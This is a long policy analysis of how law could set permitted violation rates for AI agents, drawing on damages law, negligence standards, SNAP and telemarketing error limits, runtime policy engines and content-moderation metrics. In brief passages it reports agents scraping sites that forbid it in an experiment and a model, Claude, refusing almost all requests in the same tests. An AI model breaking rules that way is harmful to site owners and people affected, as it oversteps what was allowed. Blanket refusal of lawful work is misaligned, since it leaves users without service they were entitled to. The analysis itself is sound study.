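The judges stressed that very few awards would be excessive by this test, because legislatures may punish as well as compensate. In the 1919 decision, the court even counted the "numberless opportunities for committing the offense" as a reason to uphold a stiff penalty. An operator of agents has more such opportunities than any railway company of that era, so it should not expect a reduction because of scale alone.

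Simon was right that the millionth call annoys its recipient as much as the first, but scale changes the chance that the caller has to pay. Suppose that an unwanted call does $10 of harm and that only one recipient in 50 would sue alone. A $500 penalty then costs the caller $10 per call on average, which matches the harm. A class action covers every call, so the average cost rises to $500, fifty times the harm. That is too much if calling campaigns reliably lead to class actions, but about right if only one campaign in 50 ends up in court.

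The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, and in February 2024 Simon's court postponed the constitutional question. It ordered a claims process first, reasoning that the award would probably raise no constitutional concern if 15% of the class or fewer filed claims, and that the unclaimed money might return to ViSalus. At 15%, the company would pay about $139 million. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, criticises the court for not explaining why that sum would be acceptable. The approach also makes the penalty depend on how many people file claims, which has little to do with how serious the violations were.

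Illinois faced the same problem with fingerprints. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had employees scan a finger to see their pay slips and use its computers. The state's biometric privacy law requires informed consent and sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan without consent was a separate violation. An employee who scanned twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years would have 2,500 claims, worth at least $2.5 million. White Castle estimated it might owe more than $17 billion. The majority replied that judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the law.

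The Illinois legislature changed the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data by the same method now commits only one violation against that person, who can recover damages only once. Federal judges in Illinois at first disagreed about whether the change applied to lawsuits already under way.

Counting by person helps some operators far more than others. The debt-collection law, which the Ninth Circuit contrasted with the telephone law, instead caps the additional damages in a class action at $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. The table applies each method to a million breaches at $500 each, assuming the operator is rich enough for the $500,000 limit to apply.

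| Method of counting | A million customers, one breach each | A thousand customers, a thousand breaches each |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach | $500 million | $500 million |
| Every person | $500 million | $500,000 |
| Every breach, with a cap for the class | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The Illinois reform would not help a retailer whose agent sent one late notice to each of a million customers. A cap would, but it would also reduce the penalty to 50 cents per breach and add no penalty for further breaches. Debt collectors must still compensate actual losses on top of the capped sum, which is sensible. A legislature could likewise require full compensation for losses caused by agents, cap the additional penalty, and withhold the cap from operators that cannot show due diligence.

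### Judging an AI by its injury rate

Some legal scholars would rather adapt negligence, the ordinary fault standard in compensation claims, which compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) argues that strict liability would dampen innovation, while a human standard would ask too little of machines that can outperform people. Diamantis would instead base the standard on the combined injury rate for people and AIs. Diamantis claims that this would work even when few comparable AIs exist, encourage firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall, and demand more as AI improves.

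If s is the share of the activity that AIs perform, a their average injury rate and h the human rate, the bar is

b = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Suppose, with invented figures, that people cause 10 injuries per million miles, AI drivers cause 1 on average, and AIs drive 90% of the miles. The threshold for negligence, which is the average over all miles driven, is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 injuries per million miles. A new system that causes 3 would count as negligent, although it would have met the threshold when people did most of the driving.

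That verdict may be wrong. The new system would cut injuries by 70% if it replaced human drivers, but triple them if it replaced other AIs. The rule sets the same bar in both cases, so it sometimes discourages an AI that would make people safer, contrary to the claim that it encourages all such AIs.

The bar also rises only if competitors improve. Suppose that a single company's system does all the AI driving and causes r injuries per million miles. Then a equals r, and the system passes if

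r ≤ s × r + (1 − s) × h

Subtracting s × r from both sides and dividing by 1 − s leaves r ≤ h. The system passes whenever it is at least as safe as people, even if it drives 99% of the miles. Once it drives all of them, it is compared only with itself and cannot fail. This rule would therefore put little pressure on a dominant developer to improve.

Another difficulty is that liability changes abruptly at the threshold. With the bar at 1.9 injuries per million miles, a firm whose system drove 100 million miles and caused 180 injuries would owe nothing, while one whose system caused 200 would owe compensation for all of them. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that a firm whose car malfunctioned and killed someone would not be liable if the AI had fewer accidents than the baseline, so the victim's family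 would bear the loss.

Minor violations expose a larger gap, because many of them, like most of the late renewal notices, injure nobody. If a court counted breaches instead of injuries, the combined rate would excuse whatever most people and agents do. In the scraping experiment, participants who received the plain request scraped about 51% of the sites that prohibited it, and most agents scraped nearly all of them. If people and agents made equal numbers of visits, the combined violation rate would be about 75%, and an agent that broke the rule on 70% of its visits would count as reasonable. An average can set a sensible standard only where most of those included already behave acceptably.

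*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) proposes a standard that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. According to Lawfare, it would examine the AI and its developer together, and the more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the developer would have to show. Suppose a customer writes "maybe ease off the emails a bit", and the agent takes this as a request for fewer offers when the customer meant none. Many people would have made the same mistake, so the developer would need to show only modest precautions. If the agent emailed someone who had clicked "unsubscribe", the developer would need to show much greater care.

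Unlike an average, this joint test can judge an individual breach. But it is harder to apply, because a court would have to assess both the agent's decision and the developer's methods, and the victim would see little of either. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the law-following AI proposal, defends, with qualifications, a negligence standard for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. He would add a malfunction doctrine to make carelessness easier for victims to prove. That would bring negligence closer to the Canadian defence, in which the party with the records has to explain them.

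### Who answers for an agent's breach

All these standards assume that a court can identify someone to hold liable. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, writes that many scholars treat AI as uniquely disruptive and doubt that developers or deployers should be liable in tort, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. Recent law has mostly gone the other way. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep it accurate. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred those who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that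 they took reasonable care, or that something else caused the harm.

A revised EU directive extends strict liability to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, so a developer can owe compensation for a defective program without being at fault. But the directive covers losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would not help a customer who received a late notice. Lawfare notes that the European Commission's guidelines apply the EU's ban on manipulative AI even when no human intended the manipulation.

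Who is liable can also depend on a single verb in a statute. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the appeal judges applied the verb "accessed" to the customer, not to the maker of the shopping assistant. Under another statute, the same reasoning could make a shopper liable for the actions of an agent whose design only the developer controls.

Some participants at the Cambridge workshop hoped to adapt to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Lawfare also reports a worry that it may be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent request. O'Keefe and colleagues would give the agent legal duties, but critics fear this would draw attention away from its developer. For minor violations, the employer's rule is the better starting point because the operator chose to use the agent, profits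 from its work and can compensate a customer at once, then recover the money from the developer if the design was at fault.

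## Error rates that laws and regulators already permit

Some regulators announce in advance how many errors they will accept, whereas judges usually weigh a breach after it has happened. In the United States, telemarketers may abandon up to 3% of answered calls. States will soon have to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the main food-assistance programme, if their error rate is 6% or more. Federal agencies face limits of 1.5% and 10% on improper payments. A permitted violation rate for AI agents would need the same parts as these rules.

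| | Abandoned calls | SNAP | Improper federal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | No salesperson within two seconds of an answer | A household's benefit is wrong by more than $58 | An unauthorised payment or a wrong amount |
| Exposure | Calls answered by a person | Dollars of benefits | Dollars the programme pays out |
| Time window | 30 days, per campaign | One year, per state | One year, per programme |
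| Conditions | Ring time, recorded message, records | Yearly review of sampled cases | A published estimate and a plan to reduce errors |
| After a breach | The caller loses its legal protection | The state pays 5%, 10% or 15% of benefits | The agency must explain how it will comply |

### Why diallers may hang up on 3% of people

A predictive dialler is a machine that phones more people than the salespeople could talk to, because most calls go unanswered. Sometimes too many people pick up. The machine then hangs up or leaves someone listening to silence, as the FTC (2006) explains in a notice on its telemarketing rule. The rule bans both practices, but it protects a caller that meets four conditions:

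- it abandons no more than 3% of the calls that a person answers
- it lets the phone ring for 15 seconds or four rings
- it plays a recording with the seller's name and number when no salesperson is free
- it keeps records showing that it met the other three conditions

This is the closest precedent for AI agents, because a regulator allows an operator to use a machine that the operator knows will commit violations, at a rate stated in advance.

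Congress had told the FTC to prohibit "a pattern of unsolicited telephone calls" that people would find coercive or an abuse of their privacy, and an occasional dropped call is hardly a pattern. The FTC also wanted to let telemarketers keep using predictive diallers, so the 3% limit is a compromise between what the diallers require to work and what households should have to tolerate. If AI agents did the selling, a company could start another copy whenever someone answered, and most of the technical reason for the allowance would disappear.

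The limit is stricter than it sounds because it is calculated as a share of answered calls. Suppose a dialler places 100,000 calls, people answer 20,000 of them, and the dialler abandons 1,000 of those. It has abandoned 1% of all the calls it placed but 5% of the answered calls, so it is over the limit.

The original rule measured the rate per day for each campaign. The Direct Marketing Association petitioned to measure it over 30 days instead, and the FTC (2004) invited comments on the petition. The FTC (2008) adopted the 30-day period because the daily test effectively ruled out predictive diallers for small calling lists.

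Suppose people answer 50 of a campaign's calls each day, and the dialler has a 2% chance of abandoning each one. Two abandoned calls would be 4% of the day's total, which is over the 3% limit. If the errors are independent, the campaign will abandon two or more calls on about 26% of days, even though its underlying rate is below the limit. Over 30 days, the same limit allows 45 abandoned calls out of 1,500, and the campaign has less than a 1% chance of exceeding that.

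Under the longer window, the same campaign could also abandon 45 of its 50 calls in one day and stay within the limit, provided it abandoned none for the rest of the month. An operator of AI agents could prevent this by setting a strict limit for the month and a looser one for each day.

A limit can also fail if an operator averages across different activities. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates many of the same calls under another statute, also adopted the 3% figure (FCC, 2003), but an FTC report (2003) listed the calculation method among the apparent inconsistencies between the two agencies' rules. The FCC (2012) later applied its limit to each campaign separately, to discourage intrusive campaigns. Suppose a company abandons 1% of 90,000 answered calls in one campaign and 20% of 10,000 in another. Its overall rate is 2.9%, which is within the 3% limit, but one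 in five people who answer the second campaign's calls get silence or a recording.

The four conditions do not require a caller to abandon fewer than 3% of its calls, even if it could. A caller that abandons 1% could speed up its dialler until it reached the limit. The FDA's rules on food defects, by contrast, require defects to be kept to the lowest feasible level.

The FTC's rule discourages callers from aiming too close to the limit. It bans abandoned calls but protects callers who meet its conditions, so a caller that misses one condition loses protection for every call it abandoned. A caller with 100,000 answered calls could abandon 3,000 of them without liability, but abandoning one more could make it liable for all 3,001.

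### How SNAP counts a mistake

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much they receive, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits.

Every year, state reviewers draw a random sample of households and work out what each should have received. Federal reviewers recheck about a third of these cases. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, report that the states reviewed 45,467 cases in fiscal year 2023, out of 22.2 million households. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate:

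payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits paid

Overpayments and underpayments do not cancel out. If a state pays $300 to a household that should get $200, and $200 to one that should get $300, it has spent the right total but has an error rate of 40%.

Reviewers leave out any error at or below a tolerance threshold, which was $58 for fiscal year 2026, and count larger errors in full. According to the USDA, the threshold was $5 from 1979 to 1999 and reached $50 in 2012. Congress reset it to $37 for 2014 and then tied it to the cost of a basic diet.

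Raising the threshold lowers the reported error rate without making payments more accurate. According to a 2015 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department doubled the threshold to $50 in 2012, partly because it saw benefits in an earlier temporary increase. The department reported an error rate of 3.2% for 2013, the lowest in the programme's history. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), which wants stricter rules, cites a government analysis of 2013 data in which errors below the threshold made up 38% of misspent dollars. If the same share applies to the reported rate, counting every error would have raised it to about 5.2%.

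The anti-hunger group FRAC (2025) replies that without a threshold, states would waste effort on minor discrepancies instead of focusing on the largest errors. This is a good reason not to penalise small errors, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the published figures, because reviewers have to calculate an error before they know it is small. A regulator could publish the error rate both with and without the threshold.

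According to another USDA page, states must by law recover overpayments and reimburse households that got too little, so the threshold does not cancel anyone's debt.

Wrongly refusing a household counts under a separate measure, not as a payment error, and that measure carries no comparable penalty.

### What one state would owe

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 ties each state's share of the cost to this error rate. Its lowest threshold, 6%, was already the standard for state error rates in federal law. According to the USDA (2026), the national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points and underpayments for 1.33.

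New Jersey's error rate was 6.86%, putting it in the 5% tier. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, estimate that the state would owe roughly $100 million in fiscal year 2028, which implies about $2 billion in benefits. The table shows what it would owe in each tier.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | New Jersey's approximate bill |
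|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | $300 million |
| 13.33% or more | Nothing at first, 15% after the delay | $0 at first |

The last row comes from an exception that senators added just before passing the law. A state qualifies for a delay if 1.5 times its error rate is at least 20%. New Jersey's rate was 14.33% in fiscal year 2024. If the state had not improved, it would owe nothing in 2028.

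The payments are due to start in October 2027. For the first year, a state may choose between its 2025 and 2026 error rates. After that, its rate from three years earlier applies. On 6 December 2026, leaders of the congressional agriculture committees released a farm bill that would postpone the payments to fiscal year 2030, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

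Chance affects these bills because the rates come from samples. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the average standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, is about 1.1 percentage points, while the middle tiers are only two points wide. If that figure applies to New Jersey and its true rate is 6.86%, a new sample would put the state in the 0% tier about 22% of the time, in the 5% tier 63% of the time and in the 10% tier, where it would owe $200 million, 15% of the time.

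An older SNAP penalty, still in force, allows for this uncertainty. Federal officials can fine a state only if the lower end of the likely range for its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. With the national rate at 10.62%, the threshold would be about 11.2%. A state with an estimated rate of 12.5% and an average standard error would not be fined, because its true rate could plausibly be below the threshold. But this test compares states with one another, so if all of them got worse together, there might be no fines. Diamantis's proposal to judge an AI by the average injury rate has the same weakness.

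Bauer and Schanzenbach go further and argue that changes in a state's error rate reflect sampling luck more than better or worse administration. That is probably true of small changes, but not of New Jersey's improvement. Its rate fell by 7.47 points, nearly five times the standard error of the difference between two such samples. Five states have also stayed below 6% every year since 2022, which would be unlikely if the rates were mostly luck. The rate is precise enough to distinguish very accurate states from very inaccurate ones, but not to decide between neighbouring tiers.

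The tiers also create large jumps in cost. Nebraska's rate is 5.90%, and an increase of 0.1 percentage points in 2026 would cost the state about $20 million in fiscal year 2029. New York's rate of 13.18% would cost it about $1.15 billion in 2028, but it would have owed nothing that year if its rate had been 0.15 points higher.

A gradual charge would avoid these jumps. Under a hypothetical formula, a state would pay 2.5% of benefits for each percentage point above 6%, up to a maximum of 15%. New Jersey would owe about $43 million, and another tenth of a point would add $5 million. Sampling error would still affect the bill, but a small error could no longer double the bill by moving the state over a threshold. If penalties for AI agents' violations depend on an estimated rate, they should also rise gradually above the permitted rate.

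### When states manage the number

SNAP shows how organisations respond when money depends on an error rate they help measure. From 2004 to 2015, USDA awarded states more than $220 million in bonuses, many of them for low error rates, and assessed almost $27 million in penalties. In all eight states that the Inspector General's auditors visited, private consultants or review committees were finding ways to reduce or remove errors that reviewers had already identified, so that the states did not have to report them.

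The USDA agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had examined fewer than 2% of the relevant cases. The auditors answered that they had chosen them at random, and wider checks supported their findings. A later USDA rule states that 42 of 53 state agencies were underreporting errors. Harden, the official responsible for the audit, told senators that "confidence cannot be placed" in the reported error rate.

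The federal government alleged that Virginia had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to lower the error rate, according to Legal Newsline, and the state agreed to pay $7.15 million to settle. A similar settlement with Tennessee brought the Justice Department's total recoveries to over $67 million, from eight state agencies, a consulting firm and its owner. Operators of AI agents would have the same conflict of interest if they classified their own agents' violations and paid penalties based on the result.

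States can also lower their error rate by serving fewer people. Bergh and Rosenbaum, who work for a group that opposes the new law, report that Arizona demanded more documents from applicants, sometimes including a signed statement about who lived in their home. The number of people receiving SNAP there fell by more than half in ten months. Arizona had also laid off hundreds of staff, and the law itself tightened eligibility, so pressure to lower the error rate cannot explain the whole decline. But states still have an incentive to refuse eligible people, because wrongful refusals don't raise the error rate. In the scraping tests, Claude similarly refused almost every request, lawful or not. Any permitted violation rate for agents needs a matching measure of wrongful refusals.

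The exception for high error rates gives states a reason to postpone improvement. Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data* describes how New Mexico, with a rate of 16.81%, was treating error reduction as its top priority but timing it carefully, because improving too soon could disqualify it from the delay. The state was acting openly and responding sensibly to a badly designed rule.

Boccia and Turman (2026) support the cost-sharing law and argue in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* that postponing it would let states with many errors keep passing the cost to federal taxpayers. Rachidi (2026), another supporter, adds in *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* that low-income households suffer most from improper payments. Both concerns are reasonable, since an underpaid family has less to eat and an overpaid one usually has to return the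 money. They justify charging states for errors, but not charging a state more because it cut its error rate from 14.33% to 6.86%.

### Why federal law limits both rates and totals

SNAP's error rate also serves as its improper payment rate under the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, which covers federal spending programmes generally. The Act uses a low threshold to decide which programmes need close attention and a higher one to decide whether they comply. A programme's improper payments are "significant" if either of these is true:

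- they exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of the programme's spending in a year
- they exceed $100 million, whatever the percentage

Combining a limit on the rate with a limit on the total means that a large programme's errors can count as significant even when its error rate is low. In a programme that spends $500 million a year, errors become significant at 2%, or $10 million. SNAP pays out about $95 billion, so it reaches the $100 million limit at an error rate of about 0.1%. A regulator could likewise set a maximum rate for small operators and add a fixed limit on the total for very large ones.

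An agency with significant improper payments must publish an estimate of them and plans to reduce them. To comply with the Act, the programme's reported rate must also be below 10%, and SNAP's latest rate does not meet that limit. The same limit applies to every programme, so it cannot reflect how much harm a typical error does in each. Congress has tightened the lower threshold, which is used to decide whether improper payments are significant. An earlier law, passed in 2010, set it at 2.5% and scheduled the reduction to 1.5%.

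Agencies are not automatically fined for missing the 10% target. *USDA's Compliance with Improper Payment Requirements for Fiscal Year 2024* (USDA Office of Inspector General, 2025) recommended that two of the department's agencies describe how they would bring their programmes into compliance. Repeated failures lead to further steps, which can include proposals to Congress to change the programme. Agencies therefore have less reason to falsify their error rates than states had under SNAP's bonuses, but also less reason to reduce them.

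### What exists for AI agents

No regulator appears to have set a permitted violation rate for general-purpose AI agents. The nearest equivalent is in the European Union's AI Act, which has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce a system's risks until the residual risk, the risk left after precautions, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use.

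The Act gives no percentage for either. In effect, the provider proposes its own number and must be able to defend it. This suits a law that covers everything from exam marking to medical devices, but it lets the company that gains most from a lenient threshold make the first choice. Declared accuracy is also different from a violation rate. A system that ranks 99% of job applicants correctly could still break discrimination law if its mistakes fell mainly on one group. These provisions would usually not apply to the retailer's agent, because sending offers and comparing prices are not high-risk uses.

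Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

O'Keefe and colleagues instead suggest requiring anyone who wants to deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting, especially in government, to show first that it follows the law. A regulator would need to set a minimum score for such a test. That minimum would have to depend on how the operator planned to use the agent, because a score on hard cases does not show how often the agent would break the law in ordinary work.

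*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a numerical limit. Before an agent acts, a "policy engine" checks the proposed action against each of the operator's policies and estimates the probability that the action would break that policy. It then calculates the probability of breaking at least one policy, using the same formula that Jones and colleagues applied to failures across many queries. The paper presents a design without experiments, and its authors work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing software of this kind.

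Suppose the retailer's agent is about to email a customer about a sale. The engine estimates a 1% chance that the customer has unsubscribed and a 2% chance that the offer is misleading. The combined risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. The engine can let the agent send the email, hold it for a person's approval or block the task.

The operator also sets a risk budget, B, for its whole fleet of agents. The engine adds up the scores at the end of each task and must keep the expected total at or below B while letting the agents do as much useful work as possible. Without the second aim, the engine could stay within the budget by blocking everything. Since B is a fixed total, the permitted average risk per task falls as the fleet runs more tasks. If B is 0.1, the average can be 0.1% over 100 tasks but only 0.001% over 10,000.

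However, the budget needs a clearer time window. Kaptein and colleagues explain that a B of 0.1 means tolerating an expected 0.1 policy-breaking tasks "at any moment". An operator whose fleet uses that full budget could report the same B whether tasks take a day each, which comes to about 37 violations a year, or a minute each, which comes to about 53,000.

Scoring a task only at its final step can also miss risk from earlier steps. The agent might send an email with a 5% chance of being unlawful and then close the customer's file, which carries almost no risk. Unless the policies carry the earlier risk forward, the task would add almost nothing to the total. The formula for combining policies can overstate risk because it treats them as independent. If ten policies each assign a 1% risk to the same problem, the formula gives 9.6%.

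The hardest problem is that nobody yet knows whether the probabilities are right. If an engine gives each of a thousand actions a 2% probability of breaking a rule, about twenty should turn out to be violations. Checking this requires many records in which someone has established whether a violation occurred. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that these records don't yet exist on the necessary scale and that Kyvvu's own scores indicate severity, not measured probability. Until someone collects enough of these records, an operator could appear to meet its budget while its agents broke the rules far more often than the budget allows.

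## What content moderation shows about errors at scale

For years, social media platforms have used software to estimate how likely each post is to break a rule, and people have checked some of the results. This has given the platforms records that policy engines for agents still lack. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million moderation decisions that the eight largest platforms in the European Union reported to a public database for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Even if 99% were right, the platforms made about 34,000 mistakes a day.

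Platforms were among the first companies to admit that they make mistakes on this scale. They had little choice, because people could complain in public when their posts were removed, and the mistakes were often absurd. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) describes a ban on mask advertisements that also affected volunteers making masks, and the removal of a picture of Captain America punching a Nazi because it depicted a Nazi. When human moderators went home in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter relied more on software and warned users to expect more errors.

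### Choosing between two errors

A wrongful removal, or false positive, takes down a post that broke no rule. A missed violation, or false negative, leaves up a post that broke one. Software called a classifier gives each post a score, and the platform removes posts that score above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off prevents some wrongful removals but lets more violations through.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users publish a million posts and 10,000 of them break a rule.

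| Cut-off | Violations removed | Violations missed | Permitted posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 31% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 78% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 95% | 50% |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the system caught. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is much less informative when violations are rare. A platform that removed nothing would be right on 99% of these posts, compared with 97.9% if it used the lowest cut-off.

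The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.80 prevents the wrongful removal of 18,000 permitted posts but lets through 2,000 more violations, so it is worthwhile unless a missed violation does more than nine times the harm of a wrongful removal. The higher cut-off is clearly right for rude comments but a bad choice for credible threats. An agent deciding whether to refuse doubtful work faces the same trade-off.

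A better classifier can reduce both errors at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which new language models detected celebrity impersonations better than the company's existing software and reviewers. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta has since said its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people. Several employees told the Guardian that the AI handles nuance badly, especially outside English, and that faster systems can make mistakes on a larger scale. Both sides could be right, because a 13% lower error rate produces no fewer mistakes if the system makes 15% more decisions.

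### Prevalence, reversals and the error rate of software

Platforms publish several measures of error, and people often confuse them. Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating content, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate prevalence daily for each policy at Pinterest, and note that it is hard to measure because violations are often rare and human labelling is costly.

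Meta calls prevalence its most important metric, and its *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) explains why. The company was finding over 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, but that figure didn't measure how much it had missed. Prevalence does, although it ignores wrongful removals, so a platform could reduce it to zero by removing everything.

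The appeal reversal rate is the share of appeals that the user wins. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU in the first half of 2025, when Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and other items. Users made 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, or about 35% of those in dispute. (The match is imperfect because some complaints concerned earlier removals.)

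This rate depends heavily on who complains. Users won 94% of complaints about removals for cybersecurity reasons but only 12% of complaints about removals for hateful conduct. Yet Facebook restored about 2.5% of what it had removed in both categories. Very few people complained about the cybersecurity removals.

The third measure is the error rate of automated tools. Meta measures this as the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. The company cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For example, a wrongful removal usually goes uncounted if the user doesn't appeal.

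Meta also gives separate rates for Facebook posts in each official EU language, ranging from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. All of these are higher than the overall 4.1%, so the overall figure must include something else, perhaps the 105 million accounts that Facebook closed automatically.

### Douek's case for judging the system

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that once a platform accepts that it will make mistakes, it has to decide which ones it prefers. Platforms used to treat each post as a right that trumped other interests. According to Douek, they now balance the speaker's interest against other people's, and they write rules knowing that they will misapply them at some rate. A rule that looks fair may therefore be a bad one if nobody can enforce it without many errors.

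In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) applies the same reasoning to oversight. Douek argues that regulators cannot govern so large a system by correcting individual errors, and that they should examine the decisions companies make before any case arises. These would include where to set the cut-off and how many reviewers to hire for each language. Regulators tend to demand more rights of appeal because they imagine moderation as a court that hears one post at a time.

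Facebook users complained about roughly one removal in ten, so even a perfect appeals process would have left most removals unexamined. Meta reversed 23.1% of automated removals in Italian but only 10.7% in English, and an Italian user could not have discovered this difference through an appeal.

However, a moderation system that works well overall does little for the people it wrongs, such as a shopkeeper who loses a page full of customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that people could often appeal only to more AI. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, likes much of the systems approach but disputes Douek's account of what earlier scholars believed.

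Douek argues only that appeals are not enough, which leaves room for them. They can also expose faults in the system. Meta monitors how often users appeal each tool's decisions and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. One person's appeal can then help thousands who never appealed, if the company also looks for past victims and restores what they lost.

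EU users can also take disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews decisions by Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and others (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). In its first ten months, the centre overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). People mostly bring disputes they expect to win, so this figure is not an estimate of the platforms' general error rate. The centre's rulings do not bind the platforms, so it is a weaker remedy than a court.

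### Two European laws

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break the accuracy figures down by language. The Act sets no maximum error rate, but it gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal, and it forbids platforms from deciding appeals by software alone.

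Early reports were hard to compare because each platform chose its own format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore introduced a common template and common six-month reporting periods for the largest platforms. The first period ran from July to December 2025, with reports due by the end of February 2026.

Germany had introduced penalties earlier with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which generally gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts after a complaint. Fines could reach €50 million, but the government's guidelines reserved them for systemic failures, so a platform did not risk one for a single wrong decision. In 2019 the authorities fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting the complaints it received. According to *Regulating Speech Online* (2022), Chancellor Angela Merkel criticised Twitter's decision to ban Donald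 Trump in January 2021 and suggested a law like NetzDG instead.

NetzDG penalised platforms for leaving illegal posts up, but not for removing lawful ones. In the example above, a platform that wanted only to avoid missing violations would choose the lowest cut-off and take down 20,000 permitted posts. German legislators partly corrected this imbalance in 2021 by giving users a way to contest removals, and the DSA has since replaced most of the law.

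### Why the newest error rates cannot be compared

Trujillo and colleagues collected the error figures from the first reports on the common template. The table shows three platforms' figures for automated moderation of user content. The last column is calculated from the other three columns, assuming each platform used the standard definitions and a single pool of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke a rule |
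|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

TikTok has the lowest accuracy but the highest precision and recall. This is possible only if nearly everything it counted broke a rule, as might happen if it counted only videos that its software had already flagged. Facebook apparently counted mostly content that broke no rule, so comparing the two companies' figures doesn't show which one moderates better.

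YouTube's recall implies that its tools catch 15 of every 10,000 violations. That is hard to believe, because YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions on its own initiative in the same period. It probably counted something unusual. Its accuracy was 98.9%, almost exactly what it would have achieved by removing nothing. YouTube reported advertisements separately, with a recall of 99.96%.

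Definitions of a mistake also differ. In its report for early 2025, Meta used reversals as a sign of error. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes another method, in which people re-examine a sample of removed content and decide whether it broke a rule. This method catches errors that nobody appealed, but it covers removals worldwide and includes decisions by human reviewers. Each platform judges mistakes against its own rules, so removing the same photograph could be correct on one platform and wrong on another.

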